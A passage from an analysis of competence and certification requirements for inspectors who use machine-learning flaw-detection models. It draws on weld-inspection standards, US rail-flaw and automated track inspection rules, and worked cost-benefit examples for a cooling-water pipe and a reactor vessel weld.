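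An endorsement offers the best value for most inspectors. BINDT's extra training for the total focusing method and TWI's certificate for interpreting automated ultrasonic data are precedents. The endorsement should state how the holder may use a model, since someone who can judge the model's flags hasn't necessarily shown that they can find cracks it didn't flag. ENIQ personnel certificates may already include this kind of limit, stating, for example, that an inspector has qualified to detect flaws but not to size them.

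Kinsey suggests that a technician who mainly supervises automated systems may need a fundamentally different qualification from one who scans by hand. This makes sense for someone who oversees several models and rarely scans. But a separate certificate could let people into the job who have never learned to read a weld, so candidates should first have to reach Level 2.

A narrower certificate might be enough for work on a single product. The draft aerospace standard has one called Level 1-Limited, which covers one test on a specified part. Holders need at least a quarter of the Level 1 training hours and a tenth of the experience. The certificate lasts no more than two years, nobody may hold more than three of them, and the engineering organisation responsible for the part must approve each use. This certificate would suit someone who runs a model on one type of casting, but not someone who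 supervises its use across a plant.

Employers can authorise inspectors to use a new software version within days, which no certification body is likely to match. But employers still have a conflict of interest, so their authorisation works best when the inspector also holds an independent certificate.

Only joint qualification measures P, the share of flaws that the inspector and model report together. ASNT is unlikely to offer it because, according to Kinsey, its role is to certify people and organisations, not AI systems. A qualification body could, but ENIQ prefers to qualify people and equipment separately so that it can see where any weakness lies. ENIQ's certificates for equipment and procedures remain valid until something changes, while its personnel certificates last for a limited time, so a joint certificate would lapse when something changed or the time limit was reached, whichever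 came first.

Suppose a company has 12 analysts, the supplier updates the model twice a year, and testing an analyst and the model together takes two days. Retesting everyone after each update would take 48 working days a year. Testing the analysts without the model every five years would take fewer than five working days a year. It makes more sense to test analysts with the model when it is first used in a critical inspection, and again only when an update substantially changes what it flags.

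### Operators of rail-flaw detectors

Railways also use machines to look for hidden cracks, and the American rules tie an operator's qualification to the equipment. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Track Safety Standards; Improving Rail Integrity* (2014) introduced minimum qualifications for operators. According to the text on FindLaw, an operator needs at least 160 hours of supervised experience and the employer's written authorisation for each type of equipment.

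Operators must be able to search for defects, interpret the machine's responses, tell whether the machine is working as intended, and confirm that the search was continuous and that dirt, poor rail surfaces or a malfunction did not spoil it. The same checks apply to machine-learning tools, and this list could be used almost unchanged in a rule for weld inspectors.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also defines a "valid search" as one in which a qualified operator interprets the equipment's responses, so a railroad needs a qualified operator for a valid inspection, however good the machine is. It is debatable whether this definition would allow a model to hide most of the responses from the operator.

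The rule is weaker on testing. The employer runs the examination, decides how often to repeat it, and may judge proficiency by reviewing test data the operator has submitted. The rule sets no minimum detection rate, so an employer could comply with either a demanding blind trial or an easy one.

Traditionally, the operator rides in the test vehicle, reads the data as they arrive, and stops the vehicle to verify suspicious places. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Rail Integrity and Track Safety Standards* (2020) allowed continuous testing, in which the vehicle keeps moving and someone verifies the indications later. The agency changed how operators work but still requires a qualified person, which is encouraging for other inspections.

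### The dispute over automated track inspection

A separate dispute concerns machines that measure track geometry, such as the distance between the rails and whether they are level. These machines don't necessarily use machine learning, but the argument about how much they can replace people is much the same.

US rules generally require a person to inspect main track twice a week. In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads asked to reduce these inspections to twice a month and add monthly automated ones. According to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, the railroads argued that the rules dated from 1971 and that safety had improved in tests with fewer human inspections.

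Supporters could also point to a federal appeals court ruling on an earlier refusal by the FRA. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, which favours the technology, reports in *Automated Track Inspection Goes National* that the court called the FRA's reasons "arbitrary and capricious". The court found that the railroad BNSF had made evidence-based claims that automated inspection was safer than visual inspection alone.

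The opponents mostly objected to reducing visual inspections, not to using the machines. In a letter to the transportation secretary, House Democrats Larsen and Titus (2025) also objected to giving railroads up to 72 hours to address a defect. In a separate letter, a group of senators (U.S. Senate, 2025) supported the technology but warned against letting railroads become "overly reliant" on it.

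*Norfolk Southern* (Altoona Mirror, 2026) reports the track workers' union's claim that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track-related defects and that only people can detect the rest. If so, the machine's accuracy isn't the main issue, because even a perfect geometry system would miss a defect that doesn't affect geometry. With evenly spaced visual inspections, the average time between such a defect appearing and the next inspection would be 1.75 days at two inspections a week, 3.5 days at one a week and about 7.5 days at the two a month the railroads wanted.

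In December 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) allowed railroads, for five years, to reduce visual inspections to once a week if they run automated inspections at least monthly. They must first train track inspectors, supervisors and other affected employees. If the machines find more than 2 defects per 100 miles, visual inspections return to the normal frequency.

This is a sensible compromise because human inspection increases automatically when the track deteriorates. But a machine that misses defects makes the track look better than it is, so the threshold doesn't guard against that failure. The FRA therefore kept the right to run its own measuring vehicles over the same track and to pause the waiver if its inspectors' reports differ significantly from the railroad's.

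The waiver is weakest on the competence of the person who reviews the machine's findings. Every finding counts as a defect unless a reviewer rejects it as an error, for example because a gap in the rail at a junction caused a false reading. The reviewer only has to be "trained and qualified by the railroad". The waiver requires no minimum hours or examination, whereas the operator of a rail-flaw detector needs 160 supervised hours.

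If the machine reports 24 defects in 1,000 miles and the reviewer rejects four, the rate falls to the permitted 2 per 100 miles and the railroad can keep its reduced inspections. Staff must verify defects on the track, but the waiver doesn't require them to verify rejected findings there. Even if the reviewer is honest, someone whose decisions save the employer money should have to pass an independent test, and somebody else should check a sample of the rejected findings.

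Little evidence exists so far about the waiver's effect. The Altoona Mirror reports four derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after the waiver took effect there in August. But Norfolk Southern told the newspaper that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region, so the derailments don't show that fewer inspections are dangerous. As the Federal Railroad Administration itself points out, the railroad's results there can't show that fewer inspections are safe either.

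### The cost of delay and the cost of weak oversight

Extensive competence requirements can keep a good tool out of use, so that inspectors miss flaws it would have found, but light requirements can leave inspectors signing results they don't know enough to question. How far the requirements should extend depends on how long they would delay the tool and how likely the tool is to fail without anyone noticing.

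Suppose ten new cracks appear in a plant before each outage. In the earlier example, an unaided inspector misses one of the ten on average, and an inspector using a good screening model misses about 0.5. Delaying the model by one outage while analysts train therefore means about 0.5 more missed cracks on average, and the plant must also pay for the training.

Now suppose the model flags only 60% of cracks in this plant because its equipment is unusual. The inspector and model together miss about 4.2 of the ten cracks, 3.2 more than the inspector would miss alone. If untrained analysts don't notice the problem for five outages, they miss about 16 extra cracks. If trained analysts would notice it immediately, training is worth the delay whenever the chance of such a failure is more than about 3%. If they would notice it only half the time, the threshold rises to about 5%.

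A longer delay changes the result. If the company had to wait all five outages for a new certificate, the wait would be justified only if the chance of failure exceeded about 14%, even if training always worked. Opponents of heavy requirements are therefore right to object to slow ones. A short course and a practical test before first use are easy to defend, but banning a good tool until an international committee has agreed on a syllabus could do more harm than good.

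The opposing argument is strongest when a requirement produces only paperwork. If inspectors attend a course but have no time to check the tool's output, the requirement causes delay without adding protection, and more hours of training would not solve that problem.

### A cooling-water pipe and a reactor vessel

Competence requirements could differ between two hypothetical inspections. In the first, a plant uses a model to screen simple welds in an ordinary steel cooling-water pipe, where a leak would be a nuisance and the plant has other ways of detecting it. In the second, the plant uses a model to screen a circumferential weld in the reactor vessel, which ENIQ gives as an example of an inspection that would probably need the highest qualification level.

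For the pipe, a short statement of existing evidence might be enough to qualify the model if it has worked well on similar welds. The inspectors should still have Level 2 certificates, because the welds vary and someone has to judge what the model flags. A few examination questions at their next renewal and half a day of employer training on the equipment, the software version and the warning signs would be reasonable. The direct-readout exemption wouldn't apply if technicians have to adjust the gain.

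An endorsement is worth adding if it saves more than it costs. Suppose ten inspectors would each need three days of training, at €800 a day, and the training would raise the share of flagged cracks they report from 95% to 97%. If the model flags 98% of cracks and there are ten cracked welds a year, the inspectors would find about one extra crack in five years. If a missed crack costs €20,000, the company would spend €24,000 to save about €20,000, so it would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

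For the reactor vessel, the same three days of training for four analysts would cost €9,600. If there were one chance in 1,000 that the weld contained a dangerous crack, and missing it would cost €5 billion on average, the same improvement would be worth about €98,000 per inspection. At one chance in 100,000, it would be worth about €980, so the training would not pay for itself in a single inspection.

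Nobody can measure such a small probability accurately from experience. ENIQ therefore allows a high qualification level when the consequences would be very serious, even if the calculated risk is low. On that basis, the analysts should have an independent endorsement for screening and pass a blind trial with the model before its first use. The Level 3 should pass a test on evaluating models, and the employer should authorise each analyst for the exact software version. ENIQ also expects the qualification body to be more independent at higher levels, so the company that wants to restart the reactor should not be the only judge of whether its analysts are ready.
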